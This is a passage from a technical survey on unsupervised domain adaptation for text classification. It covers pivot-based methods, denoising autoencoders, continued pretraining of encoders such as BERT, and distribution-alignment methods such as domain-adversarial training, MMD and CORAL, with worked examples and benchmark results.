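| Denoising autoencoder with adversarial training | 76.1 | 75.0 | 65.7 |
| Neural pivot prediction with word embeddings (2017) | 78.1 | 78.7 | 68.1 |
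| PBLM, vectors averaged, linear classifier | 74.8 | 73.9 | 65.3 |
| PBLM with LSTM classifier | 79.6 | **85.0** | 76.1 |
| PBLM with convolutional classifier | **80.4** | 84.0 | **76.2** |

PBLM beat the 2017 model by about 2 points between product domains and by 6 to 8 points where airlines were involved. The airline pairs were harder to begin with, because the domains differed in their balance of positive and negative reviews as well as in vocabulary. The unlabelled airline data had 1.15 positive reviews for each negative one, while the product domains had between 3.65 and 7.39.

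The gain depends on both PBLM and the classifier that uses its vectors. When a linear classifier used the average of those vectors, accuracy between products fell to 74.8%, below that of the 2017 model. Without adaptation, an LSTM and a convolutional network averaged 70.6% and 71.6%, less than the linear classifier. Ziser and Reichart also replaced PBLM with an ordinary language model and got substantially worse results, so predicting pivots seems to help more than predicting every word.

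They also found that sentiment accuracy in the target domain rose as PBLM's error at predicting pivots fell. This is useful because measuring that error requires no target labels.

### PERL

PBLM learned everything from the unlabelled text of two domains, a few tens of thousands of reviews at most. By 2019, BERT had learned from billions of words. Ben-David, Rabinovitz and Reichart (2020), in *PERL*, put the two together. (This is Eyal Ben-David, not the Shai Ben-David of the error bound.)

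PERL starts from BERT and continues its training on unlabelled text from the source and target domains, using a modified form of masked language modelling. It hides pivots more often than other words, and the network has to identify a hidden word only if it is a pivot. A classifier is then trained on the encoder's output, using the labelled source text. Because PERL uses BERT's masking, it can predict a pivot from the words on both sides, while PBLM uses only the words before it.

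PERL outperformed strong baselines on 22 sentiment adaptation setups. Ben-David and colleagues also report that it worked well in smaller versions of the model and made results more stable. Stability matters because fine-tuning the same encoder twice can give noticeably different accuracy in a new domain.

It is less clear how much of an encoder's performance on the Amazon benchmark comes from adaptation. An encoder trained on a large share of the web may already link "page-turner" to "reliable", and its training data may include the benchmark reviews. Tran and colleagues raised this contamination problem in their 2026 study and chose their encoders partly to reduce it.

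Studies no longer always use pivot methods as a baseline. The November 2026 hate-speech paper *Self-Train, Then Buy* compares its approach with four established methods for adapting without target labels, none of which uses pivots. Two continue masked language modelling on target text, before or during classifier training, and two train on predicted labels.

### What happens when a pivot changes its meaning

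Every method here depends on the pivots signalling the same class in both domains, but none of the usual selection rules checks this. A word's frequency in the two domains shows only that people use it in both, and its mutual information with the source label shows only what it signals in the source.

Electronics and film reviews provide a simple example. "Lightweight" is common in both and a good sign in the first, so it could easily qualify as a pivot alongside "excellent" and "terrible". Take four other words, again with invented weights:

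| Word | Domain and true class | "excellent" | "terrible" | "lightweight" | First new feature | Second new feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| portable | electronics, praise | 1 | −1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| crashes | electronics, complaint | −1 | 1 | −1 | −½ | −½ |
| moving | films, praise | 1 | −1 | −1 | ½ | −½ |
| shallow | films, complaint | −1 | 1 | 1 | −½ | ½ |

The singular value decomposition now gives two features. The first comes from "excellent" and "terrible" and correctly separates praise from complaint in both domains. The second comes from "lightweight" and groups "shallow" with "portable" and "moving" with "crashes", which is backwards for films.

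The labelled electronics reviews can't be used to tell which feature to trust, because both features have the same value for "portable" and the same value for "crashes". A classifier with the usual penalty on large weights therefore gives them equal weight. In a film review, "moving" adds ½ and −½, and "shallow" adds −½ and ½, so both words score zero. One bad pivot out of three has cancelled the method's whole benefit. The classifier would still get every electronics review right, so measuring its accuracy on held-back source text would not detect the problem.

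A real system has hundreds of pivots, so a few bad ones do much less damage. The errors become serious when many pivots change meaning together. The requirement that pivots keep their meaning across domains is a more concrete form of the assumption that λ, the ideal joint error, is small.

Unlabelled text can reveal some bad pivots. If "lightweight" occurs mostly with "excellent" in electronics reviews and mostly with "terrible" in film reviews, it is probably a bad pivot and can be dropped. But this check assumes that "excellent" and "terrible" are reliable, so it can only find a few bad pivots in a mostly good set.

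A small set of labelled target texts provides a better check. A pivot that occurs in 9% of texts will occur in about 22 of 250 labelled ones. That is enough to notice if a supposed sign of praise appears mostly in complaints, but not enough to measure small differences. Rarer pivots would need more labelled texts.

Few common words in product reviews change their meaning like this, but this is less certain for abusive language. Swearing, for instance, is common on many platforms, but it might be a strong sign of abuse in a news site's comments and only emphasis on a gaming forum. Swear words would then pass both selection tests and link the forum's ordinary vocabulary to abuse on the news site.

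## Learning representations by reconstructing damaged text

Pivot methods depend on a list of words that keep their meaning from one domain to the next. Another family of methods also learns from unlabelled text but needs no such list. These methods remove random parts of a text, train a model to restore them, and use the representations it learns as features for a classifier.

Researchers first used reconstruction of damaged text for review classification in 2011, training small networks from scratch on word features. Since 2019 they have mostly applied it to pretrained encoders such as BERT.

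### Stacked denoising autoencoders

An ordinary autoencoder can reproduce its input by simply copying it if its hidden layer is large enough. A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged input and has to produce the undamaged original, so it has to learn which words tend to occur together. Glorot and colleagues applied it to Amazon reviews in five steps:

1. Record which of the 5,000 most frequent words and word pairs each review contains.
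2. Delete each term in the review with a fixed probability. The best probability was usually 0.8, so the network typically saw only about a fifth of a review's terms.
3. Train a network with one hidden layer to predict which of the 5,000 terms were in the original review. A hidden layer of 5,000 numbers worked best.
4. If more layers are wanted, train another denoising autoencoder on the hidden layer of the first, with random noise in place of deletions, and stack further ones in the same way.
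5. Train a linear classifier on the hidden-layer values of the labelled source reviews, and apply it to target reviews processed by the same network.

Only the last step uses labels. Glorot and colleagues trained one network on reviews from every domain, which worked better than training a separate network on each pair of source and target domains.

On the four-domain benchmark, the method had an average error of 16.7% in a new domain, compared with 24.3% for a linear classifier on the raw terms and 21.3% for spectral feature alignment. It had the lowest transfer loss in 11 of the 12 pairs, and for each target, one source gave a negative loss.

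The size of the gain depends on the setup, however. It is 7.6 points here, but in the later comparison of pivot methods, which used different unlabelled reviews and larger test sets, a denoising autoencoder beat the unadapted linear classifier by only 2.8 points. Glorot and colleagues also took the figures for the older adaptation methods from the original papers, which used different data splits and the full vocabulary.

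They then tried 22 domains from the full Amazon collection, with the natural mix of praise and complaint:

| Method | Average error in a new domain |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on raw terms | 14.5% |
| Neural network trained only on labelled source reviews | 13.9% |
| Denoising autoencoder, one layer | 11.5% |
| Denoising autoencoder, three layers | 10.9% |

These errors look lower than those on the benchmark because most reviews are positive. Labelling every review positive would give an average error of about 19%, based on the class shares of the 22 domains. The linear classifier was only a few points better, and three layers of autoencoder removed about a quarter of its errors. The second method gained little, which shows that a more flexible classifier was not enough without the unlabelled text.

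### Averaging over every possible deletion

The drawback was slow training. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation*, measured training times of more than five hours on the four-domain benchmark and more than two days on the full collection. The network has to process the reviews many times, with different deletions each time, and researchers have to try several settings.

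Chen and colleagues simplified the network until they could calculate the average effect of the deletions instead of simulating it. Their model has no hidden layer. It multiplies the damaged review x̃ by a single matrix W, and W should make the result as close as possible to the original review x, as measured by the squared error ‖x − Wx̃‖². This is ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution:

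W = P Q⁻¹

Here P is the sum of x x̃ᵀ over all reviews and Q is the sum of x̃ x̃ᵀ. Both matrices depend only on how often pairs of terms occur together, so it is easy to work out their averages over all possible deletions. Let S_ij be the number of reviews that contain both term i and term j, and let p be the probability of deleting a term. A single term survives with probability 1 − p, and two different terms both survive with probability (1 − p)². Therefore

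P_ij = (1 − p) S_ij

Q_ij = (1 − p)² S_ij if i and j differ, and Q_ii = (1 − p) S_ii

The result is the same as training on infinitely many damaged copies of every review, but it takes one pass through the data to count the pairs and one system of linear equations. (The full model also has a constant term, which always survives.)

Chen and colleagues illustrate the purpose of reconstruction with the phrase "energy efficient", which does not appear in the book reviews used to train a classifier but is important for classifying reviews of kitchen appliances. In an invented example, the phrase occurs in 10 unlabelled kitchen reviews, "love" occurs in 40 reviews across both domains, and 8 reviews contain both. With p = 0.5 and the phrase listed before "love", the row of P for "love" is (4, 20), and the rows of Q are (5, 2) and (2, 20). Solving the equations gives the row of W that restores "love",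 with a weight of 0.42 on "energy efficient" and 0.96 on "love" itself.

A kitchen review that contains "energy efficient" but not "love" therefore gets a value of about 0.42 for "love", which the classifier has learned from book reviews to treat as praise. The model learns how words are related only because the text is damaged. If p were 0, P and Q would be identical, W would restore each term from itself alone, and the weight on "energy efficient" would be 0.

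Chen and colleagues added layers by passing the output through a function that squeezes it to between −1 and 1, then repeating the calculation on the result. The final linear classifier used the original terms and the output of every layer. They chose the only two settings, p and the number of layers, by cross-validation on the labelled source reviews.

They tested the method on the 380 possible pairs of 20 Amazon domains:

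| Method | Average error in a new domain | Time to learn the features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on raw terms | 13.93% | none |
| Original autoencoder, one layer | 10.50% | over two days |
| Marginalised version, one layer | 11.50% | about 5 minutes |
| Marginalised version, three layers | 10.47% | 14 minutes |

With one layer, the simplified model was a point worse than the original, probably because it has no hidden layer. Adding layers made up the difference, and five layers lowered the error to 10.33%. On the four-domain benchmark, the five-layer model took less than two minutes and had a lower transfer loss than the original on 10 of the 12 domain pairs.

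The time to solve the equations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so solving them for 30,000 terms would be too slow. For large vocabularies, Chen and colleagues split the terms into random groups, used each group to restore only the 5,000 most frequent terms, and averaged the results. This took 3 minutes, compared with more than a day for the original autoencoder. Both methods improved as the vocabulary grew from 5,000 to 30,000 terms, which suggests that the usual practice of keeping only the most frequent terms discards useful information.

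### Why the features carry over

Neither method trains the model to predict sentiment or to make the domains look alike. Glorot and colleagues suggest that reviews of all products share underlying concepts, such as quality, price and customer service. A model can restore a deleted "excellent" only from words that tend to occur with it, and in reviews of any product, many of these are other words of praise. In effect, every frequent word acts as a pivot, so a single word whose meaning changes between domains, like "lightweight", has less influence than it would on a short list of pivots.

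But reconstruction does not favour sentiment words either. Chen and colleagues note that their model might restore "dvd player" from "blue ray", which helps to recognise reviews of electronics but not to judge their sentiment. They give this as the reason their features, like those of Glorot and colleagues, made domains easier to tell apart.

Glorot and colleagues tested whether sentiment and domain information end up in separate features. They trained linear classifiers on five sentiment tasks and six tasks of telling two domains apart, with a penalty that makes each classifier use few features. The sentiment and domain classifiers often used the same features when trained on raw terms, but the overlap was much smaller with the learned features, so a sentiment classifier could largely ignore the features that identify the domain. This is consistent with the error bound, which only sets an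 upper limit on the target error.

This explanation also implies that reconstructing text may not teach a model about every kind of label. An opinion about a product affects many of the words in a review, so a model has to pick up on sentiment to restore missing words well. If a label left few traces in the rest of the text, the model could restore most words without learning anything about it.

### Continuing the training of an encoder

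Masked language modelling also reconstructs damaged text, but with a stronger model. It hides far fewer words and keeps the word order, so the encoder has to restore each hidden word in its place. Adaptation means continuing this training on text from the target domain. PERL uses pivots to choose which words to hide, while the plain version hides them at random.

Han and Eisenstein (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextualized Embeddings for Sequence Labeling*, tried this on part-of-speech tagging. The source was labelled 20th-century English, and the target was English from the 15th to the 17th century, with spellings such as "vnto" and "hym". They first trained BERT further on about 1.5 million words of unlabelled historical text and up to the same amount of unlabelled modern text, then fine-tuned it on the labelled modern text. The first step took 12 hours on one graphics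 card, and the second took 30 minutes.

| Encoder | All historical words | Words in the labelled modern text | Words not in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on modern text | 85.3% | 90.4% | 71.1% |
| Same, after continued training on historical text | 89.8% | 90.8% | 86.8% |

Nearly all of the gain was on unfamiliar words. Most of these words (82% of their occurrences) were in the unlabelled historical text, so the encoder had seen how people used them. Accuracy on modern text stayed at 98.2%.

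Many of the remaining errors came from differences in labelling. The modern collection gives every "to" a special tag, while the historical one sometimes tags it as a preposition, and this word alone caused 5,337 errors. This is concept shift, which unlabelled text cannot correct. Fine-tuning BERT on labelled historical text gave 98.8%.

Han and Eisenstein also trained a system on labelled news to find names in tweets. Its F1 score was 57.7 without adaptation, 58.9 after adapting to the task's own unlabelled training tweets, and 60.0 with a million more. Including the unlabelled test tweets raised it to 62.8, probably because those tweets were about a few specific events and contained the names the system had to find.

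### Broad domains and narrow tasks

*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of the method and named its two forms. Domain-adaptive pretraining continues the masked-word training on a huge collection of texts from a broad field. Task-adaptive pretraining continues it on only the texts of the classification task, without their labels. HateBERT, an encoder for abusive language, was trained in the same general way.

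They started from RoBERTa, whose original corpus was 160 GB of text, and trained it on one of four collections: 7.55 billion words and word pieces of biomedical papers, 8.10 billion of computer science papers, 6.66 billion of news, or 2.11 billion of Amazon reviews. They then fine-tuned each version on labelled examples of two tasks from its field. Every task had labelled training examples from the same dataset as its test, so the experiment measures the distance between the task and the encoder's original corpus, not between a labelled source and an unlabelled target. The scores are F1, averaged over five runs:

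| Task | RoBERTa | Domain-adaptive | Task-adaptive | Both | Wrong domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations (biomedical) | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Roles of sentences in abstracts (biomedical) | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| Purpose of citations (computer science) | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
| Relations between terms (computer science) | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
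| Extremely partisan articles (news) | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
| Topic (news) | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
| Helpfulness (reviews) | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

The largest gains were on computer science papers, whose vocabulary overlapped little with that of RoBERTa's original corpus. Sentiment classification, the field's standard test, improved by less than a point. Some differences are unreliable because their test sets were small, with 139 citations and only 65 partisan articles. The last column is a control that checks whether extra training on any text helps, such as training on biomedical papers for the review tasks. This training usually made results worse.

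Task-adaptive pretraining used far less text. Gururangan and colleagues kept only 500 labelled examples of the abstracts task. Pretraining on those 500 texts (80 KB) raised the score from 79.3 to 79.8, and pretraining on the 47 GB of biomedical papers raised it to 82.5. But 27 MB of unlabelled examples from the task's own dataset raised it to 83.4, so a little closely matching text helped more than a huge amount from the same field. The match has to be close, because when they pretrained on the text of the abstracts task and tested on chemical–protein relations, the score was 80.4, lower than RoBERTa's 81.9 with no extra pretraining.

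### Restoring words while learning the task

In the two-step recipe, the encoder stops practising on target text as soon as it starts learning from the source labels. Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, kept both going. They first continued BERT's masked-word training on target reviews, then fine-tuned it with a combined loss:

loss = w × (classification loss on source) + (1 − w) × (masked-word loss on target)

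The weight w is the labelled source text's share of each training batch. (The paper calls it λ, but it is unrelated to the ideal joint error.) A batch had 4 labelled source reviews and 32 unlabelled target reviews, so w was 1/9 and most of the weight was on restoring words.

They used the four-domain benchmark with about 20,000 unlabelled reviews per domain, and held back a fifth of the labelled source reviews and unlabelled target reviews for validation. These are averages over the 12 pairs and five runs:

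| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on the source only | 89.93% |
| Continued training on target text, then fine-tuning | 90.78% |
| Continued training, then the combined loss (UDALM) | 91.74% |

Together, the two stages removed about 18% of the source-only errors, a much smaller gain than the one from switching to an encoder. BERT with no adaptation already had a far lower error rate than the 16.7% that Glorot and colleagues reported, and its accuracy was higher than PERL's published average of 87.50%.

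The combined loss also helps decide when to stop training, which is hard without target labels. Stopping at the lowest combined loss gave 91.74%, about the same as the best fixed training length. Stopping at the lowest source classification loss gave only 91.30%, because training ended before the encoder had fully adapted. The method still improved results when Karouzos and colleagues cut the unlabelled target text, in steps, to as few as 500 reviews.

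As with the autoencoders, similarity between domains did not explain the results. Continued training on target text lowered the A-distance, but UDALM, which had the lowest target error, had an A-distance not much lower than that of BERT without adaptation.

Uppaal, Li and Hu (2024), in *How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?*, offer an explanation for why reconstructing text helps. To fill the gap in "I really ___ the movie, it was a fascinating watch", a model has to connect "fascinating" with words like "loved" or "enjoyed", and sentiment classification depends largely on such connections. They also found that hiding a very large share of the words barely changed accuracy on the source domain but sharply reduced it on the target, probably because the model then saw too little target text.

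### When the encoder has already seen the domain

BERT was originally trained on books and Wikipedia, which contain few product reviews. Later models trained on much of the web probably already had many reviews, forum posts and comments in their training data, so it is less clear what they would gain from more such text.

Gururangan and colleagues saw an early sign of this with news, which was part of RoBERTa's corpus. After training on 6.66 billion more words and word pieces of news, RoBERTa was slightly worse at restoring words in news articles, and its score for classifying news topics did not change. Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, found the same pattern in models that predict the next word, from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Extra training on scientific papers always improved prediction on similar papers, but extra training on Wikipedia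 topics, which resembled the original corpora, tended to worsen prediction on those topics. They highlighted the 20 domains with the most extreme changes, and much of the damage was to predictions of a few uninformative symbols such as line breaks. They did not test classification, so the result is stronger evidence that prediction scores are a poor guide to whether adaptation has worked than that adaptation does harm.

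Uppaal and colleagues found that target text still helped classification. They adapted T5, an older language model, from clothing reviews to film reviews. Continued training on unlabelled clothing reviews alone gave 76.5% accuracy on film reviews, and adding unlabelled film reviews raised this to 83.3%. They argue that training on target text helps even if the model's original training data included similar text, but they did not measure how many film reviews that data contained.

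The largest recent test found much less benefit. In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) trained 16 models on another 3.3 billion words and word pieces from developers' bug reports, questions and paper abstracts. They then fine-tuned each model on labeled data for 20 tasks involving such text, including sentiment and incivility, and compared it with the original.

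| Model | Original score | After continued training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 71.6 | 73.0 |
| RoBERTa base | 71.1 | 72.9 |
| RoBERTa large | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| ModernBERT base | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| ModernBERT large | 72.4 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 74.6 | 74.4 |

The average gain over all 16 models was 1.9 points, but most of that came from three models with poor original scores. RoBERTa large, for instance, originally scored almost 14 points below its smaller version, which suggests that its trouble was more with fine-tuning than with software vocabulary. Without those three, the average gain was about half a point. Peña and Herbold conclude that broad general training may be enough for this kind of text, especially in recent models. Models trained from scratch on software text alone scored an average of 9.4 points below the originals.

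The benefit of extra masked-word training may also depend on how a model was first trained. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that it helped models first trained to predict the next word more than models first trained to restore hidden words. The study covers general pretraining, not adaptation to new domains, but its result is consistent with the small gains Peña and Herbold found for most encoders.

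Continued pretraining can help when the original corpus covered the target text poorly. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) continued training a multilingual encoder on a fairly small collection of social media posts in African languages and improved its results in every language and on every dataset tested.

Extra training can also reduce a model's general ability. Peña and Herbold ran each model through a standard set of general language tests. ModernBERT large scored 67.9 originally, 69.0 after training on 2.9 billion words and word pieces of software text, and 62.3 after 3.3 billion. They used a single random seed, so part of the variation may be due to chance.

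## Aligning the distributions of source and target

Unlike reconstructing damaged text, which teaches an encoder how people write in the target domain, alignment methods deliberately train the encoder to give source and target texts similar vectors, while also training it on the labelled source text. Making the vectors similar lowers the divergence term in the error bound. A classifier that works on the source vectors should then also work on the target vectors, if texts with similar vectors belong to the same class.

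### Domain-adversarial training

The best-known alignment method comes from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Their network has three parts:

- An encoder turns each text into a vector.
- A label classifier predicts the class from the vector. It trains only on labelled source texts.
- A domain classifier predicts from the same vector whether the text comes from the source or the target. It trains on texts from both domains and needs no class labels.

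Each classifier trains to lower its own loss. The encoder trains to lower the label classifier's loss and raise the domain classifier's loss. The objective is

E = L_label − λ × L_domain

L_label is the average classification loss on the labelled source texts. L_domain is the domain classifier's average loss on source texts plus its average loss on target texts. The encoder and label classifier minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it. The researcher chooses λ, a training weight unrelated to the ideal joint error, which has the same symbol in the error bound.

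Standard training software adjusts every weight to lower a single loss, so it can't directly make one part of a network raise a loss that another part lowers. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the vectors unchanged on their way to the domain classifier. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each weight, by −λ. The encoder's weights therefore move in the direction that raises the domain loss. (In the 2015 paper the layer multiplies by −1 and λ weights the domain loss itself, so a small λ also slows the domain classifier's learning.)

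One training step goes as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of labelled source texts and unlabelled target texts, and encode them all.
2. Run the label classifier on the source vectors and the domain classifier on all the vectors, and compute both losses.
3. Adjust each classifier's weights to lower its own loss.
4. Pass both gradients back to the encoder, with the domain gradient multiplied by −λ. Add them together and adjust the encoder's weights to lower the combined loss.

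In an example with invented numbers, one encoder weight controls how strongly the word "sturdy" affects the vector. The word signals praise, so raising the weight lowers the label loss, with a gradient of −0.2. The word is also typical of kitchen reviews, so raising the weight lowers the domain loss too, with a gradient of −0.5. If λ is 0.1, the combined gradient is −0.2 − 0.1(−0.5) = −0.15, so training raises the weight. If λ is 1, the combined gradient is −0.2 − 1(−0.5) = 0.3, so training lowers the weight, and the encoder becomes less sensitive to a useful sentiment word because that word also identifies the domain.

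Choosing λ is difficult without target labels. Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation on the reviews. They trained a classifier with a given λ, used it to label target texts, and trained a second classifier in the opposite direction, from the target texts with those predicted labels to the source. They kept the λ whose second classifier made the fewest errors on held-back source labels. This method can miss a serious failure, because if the first classifier swaps praise and complaint throughout the target, the second can swap them back and score well on the source.

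### Results on product reviews

Ganin and colleagues tested the method on the 12 Amazon pairs with a network that had one hidden layer. Each run used 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews, and the test sets had 3,000 to 6,000 reviews. These are average accuracies, calculated from their results for each pair:

| Features | Linear classifier | Network, no adaptation | Network, adversarial training |
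|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 76.0% | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| Marginalised denoising autoencoder | 80.2% | 80.3% | 81.3% |

Adversarial training on the raw words improved accuracy by 0.2 points over the same network without it. Nearly all of that gain came from one pair, DVDs to electronics, where accuracy rose from 73.2% to 75.4%. Ganin and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their test gave only a 0.87 probability that the adversarial version was better. The gain on the autoencoder features was more convincing, at 1.0 point. Switching from raw words to those features helped much more than adversarial training did.

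Small differences in training can outweigh a gain of this size. *Deep Discriminative Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (AP, Dukkipati and Pandey, 2018) reports that a similar network trained on source reviews alone averaged 77.6% and beat the published adversarial results on nine of the 12 pairs.

The method worked much better on images. When Ganin and colleagues trained on computer-generated house numbers and tested on photographs of real ones, adversarial training closed almost 80% of the accuracy gap between a source-only network and one trained on labelled target images.

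### Measuring the difference directly

Alignment doesn't require a domain classifier. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between two sets of vectors with a formula. As *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it, MMD is the largest difference between the average of a function on one set and its average on the other, over all functions of limited size in a certain family. A kernel k, which measures how similar two vectors are, determines the family. For source vectors s and target vectors t, the squared MMD is

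MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t)

The first two terms of MMD² measure how similar the vectors are within each domain, and the third measures how similar they are across domains. A common choice for k is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Training adds MMD², multiplied by a chosen weight, to the classification loss.

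For example, suppose each vector is a single number, the source has texts at −1 and 1, and the target has two texts at 0. Both domains average 0, so comparing averages shows no difference. With γ = 1, the average similarity is 0.51 within the source, 1 within the target and 0.37 across domains. MMD² is therefore 0.51 + 1 − 0.74 = 0.77, which reflects the difference in spread.

Correlation alignment, or CORAL, compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015) published it in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, a title that refers to Daumé's paper on feature augmentation. It looks for the matrix A that makes the transformed source covariance as close as possible to the target covariance, by minimising ‖AᵀC_S A − C_T‖², where C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the two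 domains. In practice, if X_S is a table with one row per source text, the method takes four lines of code to calculate

X_S′ = X_S (C_S + I)^(−1/2) (C_T + I)^(1/2)

I is the identity matrix, added to keep the calculation stable. The first factor removes most of the correlation between source features, and the second adds the correlations of the target. An ordinary classifier then trains on the transformed source texts with their original labels and can be applied to target texts without transforming them.

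CORAL can lead a classifier to give weight to a word that never occurs in the source. Suppose the source is labelled kitchen reviews, the target is book reviews, and "excellent" has a variance of 1 in both. "Page-turner" never occurs in the kitchen reviews, but in the book reviews it has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with "excellent". If a kitchen review has a value of 1 for "excellent" and 0 for "page-turner", CORAL changes these values to 0.98 and 0.20. If no other words matter, a linear classifier trained on the transformed reviews with the usual penalty on large weights will give "page-turner" about a fifth of the weight of "excellent".

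Sun and colleagues tested CORAL on four of the 12 Amazon pairs, with a vocabulary cut to 400 words:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7% |
| Transfer component analysis (TCA) | 63.0% |
| GFS | 69.6% |
| Geodesic flow kernel (GFK) | 71.7% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 76.7% |
| Subspace alignment | 77.0% |
| Kernel mean matching | 77.8% |
| CORAL | 78.0% |

TCA, GFS and GFK, three published alignment methods, did worse on text than no adaptation. TCA looks for a representation in which the MMD between the domains is small, while GFS and GFK build intermediate steps between the domains. CORAL gained only 1.3 points, about the same as kernel mean matching, which reweights source texts. On a standard set of object photographs, however, no adaptation scored 37.8%, GFK 43.4%, TCA 45.7% and CORAL 46.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that word counts benefit less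 because they are sparse and only weakly correlated. Success on images is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on text.

Central moment discrepancy goes beyond averages and covariances to compare higher-order properties of the distributions, such as how lopsided they are. In *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning* (2017), it had the highest accuracy on nine of the 12 Amazon pairs, ahead of MMD and the published adversarial results. It also needed little tuning. *Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks via Moment Alignment* (2017) used the same settings for it in every experiment. Its average accuracy across the 12 pairs was 79.8%, 3.5 points above the adversarial network's.

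These measures can also help predict which source domains will transfer well. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits* (2020) found that most of the distances it tested correlated with a source-only classifier's performance in the target domain. CORAL's distance had the weakest correlation, and the study dropped it from later experiments.

### Alignment ignores the classes

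These methods compare all the source texts with all the target texts, whatever their class, so positive target texts can end up among negative source texts. AP and colleagues point out that alignment only indirectly addresses the real task of telling the target classes apart. If the class shares differ between the domains, a perfect match always mixes the classes, but mixing can also occur when the shares are equal.

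In the extreme case, the encoder swaps the classes completely, like the one described earlier that matches praise for saucepans with complaints about films. If the two distributions match perfectly, MMD is 0 and the covariances are equal, so neither measure detects the swap, and neither does a domain classifier.

One repair is conditional alignment, which matches the domains within each class. The 2019 survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* reports the argument that a single domain classifier ignores the "multimode structures" in the data, such as the separate clusters that different classes form. Conditional alignment might calculate one MMD between source and target praise and another between source and target complaints. But the target labels are missing, so the method has to use the classifier's predictions instead. If alignment had completely swapped the target classes, the classifier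 would label every complaint about a film as praise and all the praise as complaints, and both MMDs would be 0. Conditional alignment can help preserve good matches, but it can't be relied on to correct a classifier that starts out wrong about most of the target.

*Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) replaces the domain classifier with a second label classifier, and both label classifiers train on the source. Training then adjusts the classifiers to disagree as much as possible about target texts while staying accurate on the source, and adjusts the encoder to reduce their disagreement. This moves target texts away from the boundary between classes, where two accurate source classifiers can easily disagree. The method is close to the theory because the divergence in the error bound also depends on disagreement between two classifiers. It would still miss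 the complete swap, because both classifiers would give the same wrong labels.

Another approach keeps some of the differences between domains. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Based Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Sentiment Analysis*, give the example "It runs fast", which is praise for a car or a phone but a complaint about a battery. An encoder that removes all information about the domain can't tell the two uses apart. Dai and colleagues therefore train one shared encoder to hide the domain, and a separate encoder for each source domain to keep what is specific to it. To classify a target text, they combine the predictions for the source domains, giving more weight to the domains that the domain classifier scores as most similar to the text.

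A supervised contrastive loss uses the source labels to separate the classes more clearly, by pulling together texts of the same class and pushing apart texts of different classes. For a text with vector z, it is the average over the other texts p of the same class in the training batch of

−log [exp(z · z_p / τ) / Σ exp(z · z_a / τ)]

where the sum covers every other text a in the batch. The vectors all have length 1, so each product is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Tran and colleagues set τ to 0.07, which makes small differences in similarity matter a great deal. Suppose the batch contains one other text of the same class, with similarity 0.9, and one of the opposite class, with similarity 0.5. The loss is about 0.003. If the similarities were the other way round, it would be about 5.7. This loss does not align the domains, and it uses no target text at all. The hope is that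 well-separated classes in the source will also be well separated in the target.

### Unstable training

Adversarial training has a reputation for being hard to get right. Karouzos and colleagues tested it on BERT. Continued masked-word training raised average accuracy from 89.93% to 90.78%, but adding an adversarial loss when fine-tuning the further-trained encoder lowered it to 87.68%. Adversarial training did worse than the source-only baseline on all 12 pairs, and its results varied more between runs, with an average standard deviation of 1.53 points compared with 0.65.

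There are at least three reasons for this.

- The domain classifier can become too good. The gradient it sends back for a text is proportional to one minus the probability it gives to the correct domain. If it gives the correct domain a probability of 0.6, that factor is 0.4, but at 0.999 it is only 0.001, and the encoder gets almost no signal about how to make the domains more alike.
- The encoder can raise the domain loss without hiding the domain. If its changes make the domain classifier label every source text "target" and every target text "source", the loss is very high, but the vectors still identify the domain perfectly. The domain classifier only has to reverse its answers to be right again. Karouzos and colleagues saw this in their experiments, and only extensive tuning reduced it.
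- Raising the domain loss can also raise the label loss, as in the "sturdy" example, and the right balance depends on λ.

Ganin and colleagues most often selected a λ of about 0.31, while Karouzos and colleagues, using a much larger network, found that 0.01 worked best. They had to retune λ whenever they changed the setup, for example the amount of unlabelled text, which is a serious problem when there are no target labels to tune it with.

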